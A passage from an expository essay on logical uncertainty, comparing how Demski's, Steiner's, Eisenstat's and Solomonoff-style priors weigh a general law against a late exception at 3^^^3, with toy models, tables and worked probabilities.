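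Demski claims that approximations to his prior can behave in this way. If the proof of a statement is too long to find in time t, the approximation treats the statement like one that has no proof, and its probability depends on how well it fits the evidence. The probability of an unproved general law will then "tend to rise" with the number of instances that turn out true. Demski hoped this would help formalize how people reason about conjectures. He concedes, however, that even arbitrarily many instances do not bring the law's probability to 1.

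He adds that the claim cannot be made precise without more assumptions about the approximation, as the divisibility law shows. If the search is too short to find that the law implies the case n = 4, then finding that 60 is divisible by 6 does not raise the law's probability. If the search is long enough to find the proof, then the law is already in every theory that the computer builds, and the instances cannot raise its probability further. Instances can raise it only if the search is long enough to connect them with the law but too short to prove it.

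Whether a computer is in this middle range depends on the order in which it tries possible proofs. The convergence theorem holds for any order, since every exhaustive search gives the right answer in the limit, but the order can matter a great deal at a particular time limit. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an approximation can converge to coherent probabilities and still give a theorem arbitrary probabilities until it finds the proof. Two computers with the same grammar and time limit could therefore check the same hundred cases of a law and give that law quite different probabilities.

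## What low computing power does to the odds

Demski's convergence theorem is about estimates made with more and more time to look for contradictions. The objector in the 2013 exchange under *A basis for pattern matching in logical uncertainty* meant the opposite case, in which computing power is low. When the defender asked whether "the low computing power limit" was a slip for the large one, the objector said it was not, and that the key point was that the process lets in a growing number of inconsistent theories as computing power falls. The dispute is therefore about how a poor consistency check changes the odds between R and a late exception such as E_(3^^^3).

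### A process with a short check

In *Top down and bottom up logical probabilities*, Steiner gave a version of Demski's process for a reasoner with limited resources:

1. Choose a finite pool of sentences and give each a weight, larger for shorter sentences.
2. Start a theory with the axioms.
3. Draw a sentence from the pool, with a chance proportional to its weight.
4. Run a short consistency check of this sentence against the theory. Add the sentence if it passes and rule it out if it fails.
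5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every sentence in the pool is either in the theory or out of it.
6. Do the whole run many times. A sentence's probability is the share of runs in which it ends up in the theory.

Demski's method estimates one sentence at a time, draws from the whole language and gives the consistency check more time with each run. Steiner's version settles every sentence in its pool in each run and keeps the check short. The check may be weak because it stops early or because it tests for only some kinds of contradiction.

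In *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, a LessWrong discussion of Hahn's note, one commenter pointed out that some truths have no proof that uses only sentences in the finite pool. Even unlimited computing power would therefore fall short of the ideal prior.

Steiner also considered a pool of three sentences, exactly one of which must be true. The process keeps whichever sentence it draws first, and the check then rejects the other two. If the three are R, E_(3^^^3) and "neither of these", and R has a thousand times the weight of E_(3^^^3), then R ends up a thousand times as probable as E_(3^^^3). This is a small-scale version of the defender's estimate, and it depends on the check catching every contradiction.

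If the check detects no contradictions, the process adds all three sentences in every run, and each gets probability 1. The objector generalizes from this case. A sentence's weight controls how early the process draws it, but drawing R early lowers the probability of E_(3^^^3) only if the check later detects that the two conflict. With a weaker check, the order of the draws matters less, and so do the weights.

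### Four sentences and their weights

Neither side worked through an example, so the toy model below is not theirs and is only meant to test their claims. Its pool contains R, E, "not R" and "not E", where E is short for E_(3^^^3). As in Hahn's note, a sentence and its negation have equal weight. That weight is a for R and a smaller b for E, because E takes longer to state.

Suppose first that the check compares each sentence only with its own negation. R enters the theory whenever the process draws it before "not R", which happens in half the runs. The same is true of E, so each has probability 1/2 whatever a and b are. The theory contains both R and E in a quarter of the runs.

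This reasoner learns nothing from observed labels. We can add "7 carries the label" and its negation to the pool, but the check does not connect them with R, so runs that accept the label on 7 accept R as often as runs that reject it. The odds between R and E are even, as the objector said, but they were even before the reasoner observed any labels, and every label has probability 1/2 throughout. Steiner's maximum-entropy robot behaves the same way. This failure is worse than the one the objector described, because this reasoner also fails to predict the first 3^^^3 labels.

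Now suppose that the check catches every clash. R's fate depends on the first draw:

- If the first draw is R, R is in.
- If it is "not R" or E, R is out.
- If it is "not E", then R and "not R" compete on equal terms, and R gets in half the time.

The four sentences have a total weight of 2a + 2b, so

P(R) = (a + b/2) / (2a + 2b).

The same reasoning for E gives

P(E) = (b + a/2) / (2a + 2b).

If a is a million times b, R has a probability of about 50 percent and E about 25 percent. The odds of R against E are (2a + b) to (a + 2b), which is less than 2 to 1 for any positive weights. E's probability is this high because E rarely has to be drawn before R. About half of the runs rule out R by drawing "not R", and after that E and "not E" are equally likely to be drawn first, however small b is.

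This result is a problem for the defender because the check here is perfect. Even when computing power is not limited, there can be a huge gap between how often the process draws a sentence first and how often that sentence ends up in the theory. If R and E were the only patterns left after 3^^^3 regular labels, the next label would be irregular with probability about 1/3, and "kind of a toss-up" would be a fair description.

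This result doesn't depend on giving a sentence and its negation equal weight. Under the toy grammar used earlier for Demski's prior, putting "not" in front of a sentence makes it seven times less likely. With the weak check, R and E then each get 7/8, so their odds are still even. With the perfect check, the odds can approach 8 to 1, far below the defender's 34 million to 1.

### How many exceptions compete

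The four-sentence pool leaves out nearly all of R's rivals. Suppose a larger pool contains m exceptions instead of one, all equally long and mutually exclusive, along with their negations. Each has weight b, and their combined weight is still far below a.

The process will then usually settle R before it draws any exception, so P(R) is about 1/2. In the other half of the runs, "not R" is in the theory and the exceptions compete among themselves. Each draw is equally likely to accept an exception, which rules out all the others, or to accept a negation, which removes only that one exception. All m exceptions drop out only if the process draws m negations in a row, with probability 2^−m. By symmetry the exceptions share the rest equally, so each has probability

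P(E) = (1 − 2^−m) / (2m).

For m = 1 this is 1/4, as before. For large m it is close to 1/(2m), which makes R about m times as likely as any one exception. The table gives values for when a is a million times b.

| Exceptions in the pool | When the check catches clashes | R | Each exception | Odds of R against one exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | at each draw | 50% | 25% | 2 to 1 |
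| 10 | at each draw | 50% | 5% | 10 to 1 |
| 1,000 | at each draw | 50% | 0.05% | 1,000 to 1 |
| 1,000 | only after the run | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 to 1 |

These odds no longer depend on b, but they reintroduce the length penalty, because the number of possible names grows exponentially with their length. With 32 symbols there are 32^5, or about 34 million, strings of five characters. If each named a different number, R would be 32^5 times as likely as E_(3^^^3), which is exactly the defender's factor of 2^25. But most strings name nothing. If only one in a thousand named a number, the factor would be about 34,000.

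The larger estimate of 2^75 does not hold for this pool. It included 50 bits for phrases such as "except at" and "and then resumes", but every description of an exception has to use those words, so they do not add to the number of rivals.

### Very strong statements

The defender ended the exchange by claiming that when two very strong statements contradict each other, being drawn first is closely related to being in the final theory. The defender gave no argument for this, but adding labels to the pool supports it. R and E are strong in the sense that each settles the label of every odd number, so a single irregular label is almost always enough to refute both.

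Suppose that, out of a million draws, about 1,000 produce R, 1,000 produce "not R", one produces E and one produces "not E". Each of the others labels an odd number for the first time, and half of these labels are irregular. The first irregular label rules out R, and also rules out E unless it falls on E's one exception. On average it arrives within about two draws. R is accepted only if the process draws it before then, which has a probability of about 0.2 percent, compared with about 0.0002 percent for E. The odds of R against E are therefore about 1,000 to 1, the ratio of their weights, even with only one exception in the pool.

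There is no longer time to wait for the process to draw either pattern's negation, so each pattern's chance is roughly proportional to how often the process draws that pattern. This requires a pool with many unsettled labels. With only five, the process will often find all five regular before it draws either pattern, and the odds fall back to about 2 to 1. A few dozen are enough to keep the odds near 1,000 to 1, and Demski's full language has infinitely many.

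Suppose the check misses the clash between R and E but still compares each pattern with the labels. Once R is in the theory, which happens in about 0.2 percent of runs, the check rejects every irregular label. Then only "not E" and the regular label at E's exception can keep E out. If the pool lacks that label, E gets into about half of the theories that contain R, and the odds fall to about 2 to 1. If the pool has it, the label will usually be drawn long before E because it takes fewer symbols to state. At 5 bits a symbol, even a sentence three symbols shorter is about 33,000 times as likely on each draw, which is enough to keep the odds close to 1,000 to 1.

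If the check cannot compare patterns with labels either, labels rule out nothing and both patterns return to 1/2. The defender's reply therefore needs a check that can compare a pattern with a single label, and a pool that includes the label at the exception.

### When the check comes too late

In the last row of the table, the reasoner lets every run finish and then discards those that contain a contradiction. During a run, the process accepts R and each of the m exceptions independently with probability 1/2. The consistent outcomes are R alone, any one exception alone, or none of them. These m + 2 outcomes are equally likely, so R and each exception have probability 1/(m + 2), and the odds between R and any one exception are even for any m. The weights do not affect these odds because contradictions are checked only after the run.

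A similar disagreement arose in *Results from MIRI's December workshop* over three statements, a, b and c, of which exactly one is true. If we choose all the truth values at random and discard the combinations that break the rule, each statement has probability 1/3. If we settle a first, then b, and respect the rule as we go, a has probability 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each. One commenter thought the second method was a mistake in Hahn's note, then noticed that keeping only the consistent sets amounts to a uniform prior over truth values. Another participant objected that such results depend heavily on which sentences are in the pool. The toy model has the same problem, since R's probability of 1/(m + 2) shrinks towards zero as we add exceptions.

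A check that works at each draw but sometimes fails has a related problem. Go back to the pool with many exceptions and no labels, and suppose that in one run out of a hundred the check misses every clash except that between a sentence and its own negation. In those runs E has probability 1/2, which alone gives it 0.5 percent overall. R has 50 percent, so the odds cannot be much better than 100 to 1, however many rivals there are. In general, if a share f of the runs miss the clashes, the odds of R against one exception are about

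1 / (f + (1 − f)/m).

With 34 million rivals, the odds reflect the full length penalty only when f is well below one in 34 million. Demski's rising time limit reduces f, but slowly. Suppose the check needs 1,000 steps to find the clash and the limit rises by one step with each run. The first 999 runs miss it. After 100,000 runs, they still make up about 1 percent of the total, and the odds take about 34 billion runs to reach even half of their final value. This is the strongest case for the objector, because a computer can have stopped missing the clash and still report odds that mostly reflect its early failures. Discarding the early runs would solve the problem if the computer could identify them.

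### How weak the check would have to be

The clash between R and a late exception is very easy to find, but all this assumes that a short check might overlook it. Under R, the number 2k + 1 carries the label for every k ≥ 0. The first N odd numbers end at 2N − 1, so under E_N the next odd number, 2N + 1, lacks the label. Setting k = N in R gives a contradiction in one step.

This step is the same for N = 4 and N = 3^^^3, because the computer can put the five characters "3^^^3" into the formula without working out anything about the number they name. It doesn't need the rest of the theory either, so even a check that only compares pairs of sentences would find the contradiction, as long as it tries putting the terms of one sentence into the "for all" of the other. A limit of a few thousand steps should be more than enough if the theory is short, but an inefficient search through a long theory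 could use them all on other substitutions.

Some comparisons with 3^^^3 are costly, depending on how the check goes about them:

- "7 lacks the label" contradicts E_(3^^^3) only because 7 is not the exception. A program that first tries to write out 3^^^3 in digits will never finish. One that knows a simple lower bound, such as 3^^^3 > 27, needs only a few steps.
- Exceptions at N and M exclude each other only if N and M are different numbers. The names 3^^^3 and 3^^(3^^3) look different but name the same number, and for more complicated names it can be very hard to tell.
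- A regular pattern may take the form of a step rule: 1 carries the label, and whenever an odd number carries it, so does the next. Getting from this rule to one very distant number can take an enormous proof.

The logician George Boolos gave an example of the last kind in 1987. Ketland (2022), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, describes it as an inference from five premises whose shortest derivation in a standard system of first-order logic is astronomically long. In effect, the premises are that a property holds of 1 and passes from each number to the next, and the conclusion is that one particular gigantic number has it. In a message about the example, Ketland explains that a first-order derivation has to reduce the number's name to a string of successor signs, each meaning "the next number". The number of signs in the string would be at least the value of a tower of exponents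 made of 65,536 twos.

In second-order logic, where "for all" can also range over properties, the proof takes a page or two. Kurt Gödel found in 1936 that such reductions in length can exceed any computable function of the shorter proof's length, as Ketland recounts elsewhere. Whether computing power counts as low therefore depends on the axioms and the logic as well as the machine's speed. A step rule that seems too hard for one check may be easy for another that has an axiom of induction for the label.

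Still, Boolos's example doesn't support the objector's argument. It would apply if the rival claim were only that the odd number after the first 3^^^3 lacks the label. But E_(3^^^3) also includes the claim that the odd numbers before it have the label, so it contains two neighbouring odd numbers, one with the label and one without, which immediately breaks the step rule. The exception pattern as the objector stated it is therefore easy to refute from either form of the regular pattern.

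A check can treat R and E equally only if it does not examine what is inside a "for all" sentence. Limiting its running time is not enough. At least one serious proposal uses such a check.

### Checking only "and", "or" and "not"

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior by Sam Eisenstat that follows Demski's process but checks only for propositional consistency. The check applies the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and treats a sentence that begins with "for all" as a single unit. It therefore detects no conflict between R and "9 lacks the label" until the theory contains the sentence "if R, then 9 carries the label".

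In return, the check always finishes, because it goes through only finitely many combinations of truth values. A computer can therefore calculate the prior to any accuracy in finite time, which is impossible for Demski's ideal prior. If someone proves every logical truth in turn and the reasoner updates on each proof, the reasoner eventually finds the conflicts that the check missed, and the probabilities become fully coherent in the limit.

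Eisenstat mainly wanted to protect the reasoner from a hostile teacher. If the reasoner uses an ordinary computable prior, a teacher who proves only true statements can choose their order to push the reasoner's confidence in some sentence up and down as often as they like. Eisenstat prevents this by treating the random sequence as the order in which proofs arrive. When someone proves a sentence, the reasoner updates on the fact that it came next. Any sentence still undecided could come next, so its probability can never fall below the chance of drawing it.

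For R in the earlier example, this gives a floor of 2^−45. The same reasoning also gives a floor for E_(3^^^3), but we can infer little from the two floors about the odds between R and E_(3^^^3).

This way of updating also changes how much a reasoner can learn from a label. Suppose a pool contains R, "7 carries the label" and their negations, all with equal weight, and someone has proved that R implies the label. R starts with probability 3/8. If the reasoner keeps only the runs that accept the label at some point, R rises to 3/5. If the reasoner instead treats the label as the next item in the sequence, R rises only to 1/2. R gains because "7 lacks the label" can no longer rule it out, but having predicted the label does not raise its probability further.

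### Whether every method fails in the same way

The defender also replied that every process lets in inconsistent theories when computing power is low. This is mostly right for methods that give probabilities to sentences. Steiner compared Demski's process, Christiano's and his own in *Top down and bottom up logical probabilities* and found that all three depend on the same sort of check. Similarly, Christiano's starting weights matter only if the reasoner has noticed that sentences of different lengths compete.

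Methods that weigh whole patterns can avoid this. In the workshop discussion, Steiner pointed out that a complexity prior over patterns assigns weight directly to the possible labellings, rather than to arbitrary statements about them. Suppose two rules, R and E, produce labels, and R has 34 million times the weight of E. To predict the next label, the reasoner finds the label each rule gives and adds up the weights behind each label. The rules agree for the first 3^^^3 odd numbers and disagree at the next, where R's label still has 34 million times the weight of E's. The reasoner never has to search for a contradiction between the rules.

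This reasoner must still work out what each rule predicts, which can be hard. The method also covers fewer cases, because many mathematical statements are not rules for labelling numbers, and with a typical unproved conjecture the mathematician already knows the definition but cannot calculate what it implies. However, "every process" is too strong for Steiner's puzzle, where the only question is which rule lies behind a label.

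Gaifman's *Reasoning with limited resources and assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements* (2004) makes the limits on computing power explicit. As Demski summarizes it, Gaifman defines probabilities only for a finite set of statements and requires them to be consistent only with respect to deductions that stay within that set. A reasoner may therefore hold contradictory beliefs, provided that every proof of the contradiction uses some statement outside the set.

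Suppose the set contains R, E_(3^^^3) and their negations, and the shortest chain between the two patterns goes through the statement "2 × 3^^^3 + 1 carries the label". Without this statement in the set, the reasoner may give R and E_(3^^^3) a probability of 0.9 each. Adding it limits their total probability to 1, because R can be no more probable than the statement, and E_(3^^^3) no more probable than the statement's negation. But the reasoner may still give each pattern 1/2, or give E_(3^^^3) 0.9 and R 0.1, because consistency alone doesn't require shorter sentences to be more probable.

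### A time limit that one can state in advance

Demski's theorem gives no limit on how long the estimate will take to become good, so a reasoner can't tell whether it is still in the range where weak checks distort the odds. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018) aims to keep the known time limits of Eisenstat's prior while letting the reasoner learn more than the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Logical inductors handle limited computation differently, using prices instead of random theories.

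The 2018 proposal draws random programs as well as random sentences. Each program acts as a constraint that accepts or rejects a list of sentences within a time limit that depends on the list's length. When the process draws a new sentence, it runs every constraint in its pool on two continuations of the list, one with the sentence and one with its negation. It drops any constraint that runs out of time or rejects both. The constraints that accept only one continuation are grouped by which one they accept. The process picks one of these two groups at random, with probability proportional to the group's total weight, and drops the other from the pool.

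The time limit is known because the process adds either the sentence or its negation at each draw. After a certain number of draws, it has almost certainly settled any given sentence, and each draw takes a bounded time. The post first said this should be possible but did not give a full proof. A later note claimed that the approximation still works after a further adjustment, but with very loose bounds.

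R and E_(3^^^3) can both be constraints in this process. They accept the same continuations for 3^^^3 odd numbers, so they stay in the pool together and nobody has to find the contradiction in advance. At the next number they are in opposite teams. The post rejects choosing between teams with a fair coin, because a reasoner with enough rival constraints would then get half of all problems wrong forever. With weighted teams, R wins unless the exceptions at that number have comparable weight, so the length penalty still has an effect despite the strict computing limits.

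Late exceptions can still arise in another way, however. A constraint may work well for a very long time and then reject both continuations, at which point the process drops it. According to the post, parts of this prior therefore describe a world in which a rule holds for a long stretch and then lifts. The later note describes a worse case. Some useful constraints can eventually leave themselves no allowed continuation, and if the process runs far enough ahead, it becomes nearly certain that such a constraint will stop holding, even though it has held so far. Giving simple constraints more weight does not prevent this, because the expected break comes from the constraint's own inability to continue.

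## Exceptions at numbers with short names

3^^^3 would still have a five-character name even if the reasoner caught every contradiction. To see how much of the objector's problem remains, we can give the reasoner unlimited computing power and a prior over whole labellings, so that it has no contradictions between sentences to find.

The usual choice is the prior over bits that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, which was Demski's starting point. It gives a string x the probability M(x) that the computer's output begins with x when the program is chosen by fair coin tosses. Each program of ℓ bits has probability 2^−ℓ. No computer can calculate M exactly, because there is no general way to tell which programs will keep printing.

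To apply this to the puzzle, we take the odd numbers in order and write 1 for each that has the label and 0 for each that does not. R is then an endless string of ones, and E_N is N ones, a zero, then ones forever. After n regular labels, the reasoner wants to know the chance that the next symbol is 0.

### The chance of a zero after n ones

Marcus Hutter (2007) proves in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that this chance is 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor that is the same for every n.

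The lower bound comes from extending the shortest program for n so that it prints n ones and then a zero. The extended program is longer than K(n) bits by a fixed amount, so the zero has probability at least a fixed fraction of 2^−K(n).

To find the upper limit, we use the fact that n can be recovered from any program that prints n ones and then a zero, by running it and counting the ones. No such program can therefore be much shorter than K(n) bits, and a theorem about these priors shows that their total weight is at most a fixed multiple of 2^−K(n). The program "print ones forever" has a fixed length, so a run of n ones has at least a fixed positive probability for every n. Dividing the first weight by the second shows that the probability of a zero after n ones is also at most a fixed multiple of 2^−K(n).

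Pierre-Simon Laplace gave an older answer. He treated such a sequence as tosses of a coin whose bias was equally likely to have any value. After n ones in a row, his rule gives the next zero a probability of 1/(n + 2), the same as Carnap's method. Laplace believed that the sun had risen for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, so he put the chance that it would not rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215.

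For most n the two answers are close. Hutter notes that 2^−K(n) is at most 1/n for most n, and K(n) is never much more than log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n, so 2^−K(n) is never much less than 1/(n (log₂ n)²). The two answers differ much more when n is huge and has a short name. The table uses 5 bits per character of the name as a stand-in for K(n).

| Regular labels seen (n) | Chance of a zero, Laplace | Chance of a zero, Solomonoff, ignoring the constant factor |
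|---|---|---|
| A typical number near 10^6 | 1 in 10^6 | between 1 in 10^6 and 1 in 4 × 10^8 |
| A typical number near 10^100 | 1 in 10^100 | between 1 in 10^100 and 1 in 10^105 |
| 10^100 itself | 1 in 10^100 | 1 in 10^9 |
| 3^^^3 | 1 in 3^^^3 | 1 in 34 million |

The last figure is again the 2^25 from the defender's length argument. On this prior, the label after the first 3^^^3 is not a toss-up unless the constant factor is enormous. But the reasoner is no surer of it than after an ordinary run of some millions of labels.

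Numbers near 3^^^3 may also be exceptions. "3^^^3−1" takes seven characters, so the chance of a zero there is about 1 in 34 billion, far above Laplace's figure. The chance falls only as the distance from 3^^^3 becomes harder to describe.

*Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map* (2024) makes the same comparison and warns against reading too much into it. At a simple n, the reasoner still expects another 1, but with less confidence than at a typical n. The paper also constructs an example where this lower confidence is justified, because a long string of zeros changes to ones at an algorithmically simple point. After a run of k zeros, Laplace's rule gives such a change a probability of only about 1/k.

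Hutter calls these points "magic numbers" and admits that the behaviour looks odd, since his ideal predictor gives doom a higher probability on day 2^20 than on a random day of about the same date. He defends it by noting that people expected software to fail on 1 January 2000, and that the number of cells in an early embryo goes up in powers of two. He adds that we often do not know exactly when a sequence began. For example, nobody knows how many ravens ornithologists have seen, and averaging over the possible counts smooths out the spikes in probability. This does not apply to Steiner's robot, because it has an exact count of the odd numbers that come before any given one.

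A prior without spikes is easy to design. Hutter modifies Laplace's model by giving positive weight to the coin that always lands on 1, which lowers the chance of a zero after n ones to 1/(n + 2)². That chance is about 1 in a million after a thousand ones and negligible at 3^^^3. But this prior also gives almost no chance to a rule that changes at 10^100, although such a rule is easy to state.

### A finite number of errors and a very slow loss of doubt

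The spikes cannot be high very often. If the reasoner gives probability p to the next label being regular, it gives 1 − p to an irregular label, and 1 − p is at most −ln p. Over a run of regular labels, the 1 − p terms add up to the total probability it gave to irregular labels. The −ln p terms add up to −ln of the probability of the whole run, which is at most ln(1/P(R)). With the earlier figure of 2^−45 for P(R), the first total is at most 45 × ln 2, or about 31, over the infinite run. A reasoner who guessed each label at random according to its own probabilities would therefore expect at most about 31 wrong guesses over that run.

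Hutter points out that, for a fixed number of observations, this total gives no guarantee about the next one. For the magic dates, he advises us "to be more prepared but not to expect the unexpected".

The probability of the general law, however, depends on all the exceptions still ahead, and some of them have short names no matter how far the run has gone. Suppose we build names from digits and arrows at 5 bits a character. The largest number with a five-character name is then 9^^^9, and until the run passes it, at least one exception with a weight of about 2^−25 is still possible. After that, the exception at 9^^^^9 keeps a weight of about 2^−30 until the run passes that number too. Extending the run from 9^^^9 to 9^^^^9 therefore lowers this minimum doubt by a factor of only 32. Under the invented prior in the first section, by contrast, making the run ten times as long always cuts the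 combined prior of the later exceptions to about a tenth.

Leike and Hutter (2015) state the general result in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*. Let m(t) be the smallest value of K(n) for n ≥ t. After t observations that agree with a law, the probability that the law is false is still at least a fixed fraction of 2^−m(t). The function m grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

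To see why, suppose some computable function f grew without limit and always stayed below m. For any k, a program could search for the first t at which f(t) reaches k. The program would be little longer than the roughly log₂ k bits needed to specify k, so K(t) is far below k when k is large. But m(t) is at least k, so every number from t upwards, including t, needs at least k bits. This is a contradiction, so no such f exists.

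The chances of an error at each step thus have a finite sum, so the remainder after t steps tends to zero, but finiteness alone doesn't determine how quickly. Here the remainder depends on the simplest number still ahead, and no computable schedule gives, for every fraction (one in a billion, say), a time by which the remainder will have fallen below that fraction of its starting value.

### Black ravens that lower belief

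A regular label might not raise the probability of R even slightly. Leike and Hutter show that under Solomonoff's prior, seeing a black raven sometimes lowers the belief that all ravens are black. This violates a principle that the philosopher Jean Nicod held for natural laws: seeing an F that is a G increases our belief that all Fs are Gs.

They give an example with three main possibilities. Every object is a non-black non-raven (probability 1/2), every object is a black raven (1/4), or the first object is a black raven and all the others are non-black ravens (just under 1/4). The tiny remainder goes to everything else. The law that all ravens are black therefore starts with a probability of at least 75 percent. If the first object turns out to be a black raven, the first possibility is ruled out and the other two are about equally likely, so the law's probability falls to about 50 percent.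 It falls because the observation, though consistent with the law, rules out the hypothesis that contributed most of the law's probability.

For any observation, we can sort the remaining programs by whether they fit the law and whether they predicted the observation. Among those that predicted something else, A is the total weight of programs that fit the law and B is the total weight of programs that break it. Among those that predicted correctly, C is the total weight of programs that fit the law and D is the total weight of programs that break it later. E is the total weight of programs that have stopped printing. The observation lowers belief in the law exactly when AD + DE is greater than BC.

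In Steiner's puzzle, restricted to the odd numbers, A is zero, because a program that predicts the wrong label, 0, violates R. Only the silent programs can then make a regular label lower the probability of R. In the original version of Solomonoff's prior, they count in favour of the law because they have printed nothing against it, and they make belief in the law fall infinitely often even along an endless run of black ravens. Normalizing the prior removes them by rescaling the chances at each step so that they add up to 1. E is then zero, and every regular label raises the probability of R. The normalized version suits the puzzle better, since a program that goes silent does not label all the odd numbers.

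With more kinds of observation, the normalized prior can still break Nicod's rule, but only finitely often if the true sequence is computable. Leike and Hutter conclude that the rule is wrong and support this with an example from the statistician I. J. Good. One world has 100 black ravens and a million other birds, and another has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird drawn at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, where the law that all ravens are black is false.

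Good's example depends on random drawing, but the robot hears the odd numbers in a fixed order, and R and E_(3^^^3) predict the first 3^^^3 labels equally well. The failure of Nicod's rule there therefore doesn't make the late exception more probable relative to R.

### How the language decides which exceptions are cheap

K(n) depends on which universal computer runs the programs. Switching computers changes every K(n) by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. This may not matter much for long sequences, but Hutter concedes that predictions from short ones can be arbitrary. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that each universal computer has its own prior and its own predictor, so we know what to predict only after choosing a computer.

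Goodman's word "grue" shows that how complicated a law seems can depend on the language used to state it. An object is grue if it is green and observed before a certain time t, or blue and not observed before t. "Bleen" swaps the colours. An English speaker finds "all emeralds are grue" more complicated than "all emeralds are green", because explaining "grue" requires mentioning t. But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention t to explain "green", and so would find "all emeralds are green" more complicated.

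We can define a word of this kind for the labels. A number has the starred label exactly when it has the ordinary one, except at the odd number just after the first 3^^^3 odd numbers, where the two labels are opposite. In a language whose basic word is the starred label, E_(3^^^3) becomes "every odd number has the starred label", and R becomes a law with one exception. If stating that exception takes 75 bits, as in the earlier estimate, odds of 2^75 to 1 for R become odds of 2^75 to 1 against it. The theorem about changing computers permits this, because a difference of 75 bits in each direction is an ordinary constant.

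A suitable choice of universal computer can produce the objector's 50-50 odds. In their raven example, Leike and Hutter mix a chosen set of weights with a small share of Solomonoff's prior, and the result is again the prior of some universal computer. If we give R and E_(3^^^3) 49.5 percent each and the ordinary prior the remaining 1 percent, then after 3^^^3 regular labels, even a reasoner with unlimited computing power puts the chance that the next label is irregular at about a half.

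The exceptions exclude one another, so if R has a prior of 2^−45, at most 2^45 of them can have a prior that high in any one language. Someone who wants to give E_(3^^^3) a short description has to choose that exception in advance and build its number into the language.

Ordinary languages also differ in which numbers they can name briefly. If we could write numbers only as strings of digits, the name of 3^^^3 would be as long as its size suggests, and the spike would vanish. But a language that can describe every computation can define the arrows and then name 3^^^3 briefly. Demski's first-order language with the axioms of arithmetic has the same power, so its lack of arrow notation lengthens the description of the late exception only by a fixed amount.

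Hutter's remedy is to measure the length of a hypothesis given our whole scientific background. The lengths then differ less between reasonable computers. For Steiner's robot, the relevant background is the notation of whoever defined "odd". People who write mathematics have a short word for odd numbers and a short name for 3^^^3, but no word for the starred label.

### When nine tenths of the cases are true

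A reasoner who knows how many exceptions there are, but not where they fall, also tends to expect them at simple numbers. Participants at the December 2013 workshop tried to list what a good prior over mathematical sentences should do, and Hahn gives four requirements. The prior should be computable and quick to update, and it should converge as the pool of sentences grows. Any sentence of ℓ bits that logic does not rule out should have a probability of at least 2^−ℓ. Finally, a reasoner who learns that 90 percent of a sequence of statements are true should give each one a probability of about 0.9 unless logic implies otherwise.

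According to Hahn, Demski's prior meets the second and third requirements but fails the last. The failure is the earlier problem of the 10^100 unrelated statements, φ(1) to φ(10^100). Cases with short descriptions get a probability of only about 0.5, because the process settles them by coin toss before it has reached the allowed number of false cases. Hahn's example is φ(c), where c is found by multiplying 7^7^7^7 by pi, rounding down, and keeping the last hundred digits. This gives c a short description, but nobody would expect φ(c) to differ from any other case.

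The commenter from the earlier dispute over a, b and c thought Hahn had conditioned wrongly here. The process treats φ(n) and its negation alike, so every combination of truth values starts out equally likely. If we keep only the combinations in which exactly 90 percent of the statements are true, each statement is true in 90 percent of them. On this view, the coin tosses in the note come from changing the process halfway through rather than conditioning on a fact.

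Hahn defended the result with a smaller case. He kept the same a, b and c and added q, "exactly one of a, b, c is true", and its negation. Suppose the process settles a, then q, then b, then c, flipping a fair coin for each unless the earlier results force the answer. This order would be typical if a and q were short and b and c were long.

- With probability 1/4, a and q are both true. Then b and c must be false.
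- With probability 1/4, a is false and q is true. Then b is true half the time, and c is true the other half.
- In the remaining half of the runs q is false, and we discard them.

Of the remaining runs, a is true in half, b in a quarter and c in a quarter. Discarding runs is the approved way to condition, but it still assigns 1/2 to a, whereas symmetry would assign 1/3.

The commenter's calculation wrongly assumes that all combinations stay equally likely. They do if the pool contains only a, b, c and their negations. If it also contains q, their probabilities depend on when the process draws q.

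| Order of settling | P(a) given q | P(b) given q | P(c) given q |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, q | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| a, b, q, c | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| a, q, b, c | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| q, a, b, c | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the full problem, the statistical statement almost has to come early. If fair coins settled all 10^100 cases first, the chance that exactly 90 percent came out true would be about 2 to the power of −0.53 × 10^100. But if the statistical statement takes 500 bits to write down, Hahn's third requirement gives it a probability of at least 2^−500. So in nearly all the runs that contain it, the process must have accepted it, or something that implies it, long before the quota of 10^99 false cases was full. In these runs, φ(c) might come before or after the statistical statement. Whichever comes first, a fair coin could settle φ(c), because one more false case makes no noticeable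 difference to a quota that large.

So Hahn's reply succeeds against this objection. It also shows that two of the requirements conflict. Weighting all combinations equally would give φ(c) its probability of 0.9, but only by making the statistical statement far too improbable.

### Short theories with nine tenths true

Demski was not convinced either, for a different reason. He answered that the cases may be logically independent but are not independent in probability, because his process also draws general laws. Learning that 90 percent of the cases hold eliminates every law that does not fit and greatly raises the probability of one that does, "φ holds for exactly the numbers not divisible by 10". Theories with 10^99 exceptions scattered by coin tosses are only one sort that the process can produce, and not a simple one.

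A few rules of this kind can restore the expected answer. There are ten rules of the form "φ holds unless the last digit is d", one for each digit, and each is true of exactly 90 percent of the numbers up to 10^100. If the rules have equal weight, φ(c) gets 0.9, because nine of the ten make φ(c) true for any number c. First-order logic also has no ready-made way of counting, which helps Demski's case. A sentence that mentions divisibility by 10 is probably much shorter than one that counts 9 × 10^99 true cases, in which case the process would draw it far more often. Nobody in the discussion worked out which kind of run dominates.

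The next question was what happens without these rules. Suppose the cases are random, each true with probability 0.9, and the reasoner has already observed a very large number of them. The observed cases follow no simple rule, so they refute "not divisible by 10". Will the simple cases among the next 10^100 still get a probability of about 0.5?

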